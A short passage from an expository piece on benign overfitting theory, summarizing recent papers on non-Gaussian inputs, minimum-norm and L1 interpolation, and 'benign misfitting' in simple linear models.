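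The most recent extension, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026), shows that the Gaussian assumption matters for some rules but not others. It studies linear regression with independent inputs that need not be Gaussian. For the minimum-norm rule in Sahai's papers, it finds benign overfitting under the same conditions as Bartlett's group. Earlier work had shown that the rule that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, instead of their squares, can also overfit benignly with Gaussian inputs. The paper proves that this rule's error can grow without limit as training examples are added if the inputs take only two values, a positive number and its negative.

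The part of the objection about linearity is harder to answer. In the two-level model, the favoured features are fixed before training begins, and the theory describes what happens if they are the right ones. A neural network changes its features as it trains, and these theorems do not explain how it comes to favour useful ones. Sahai still works with very simple models. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies benign misfitting, in which a model predicts well but fits its own training data worse than always answering zero would. The paper calls its training data a "deliberate caricature" of a high-dimensional Gaussian sample.
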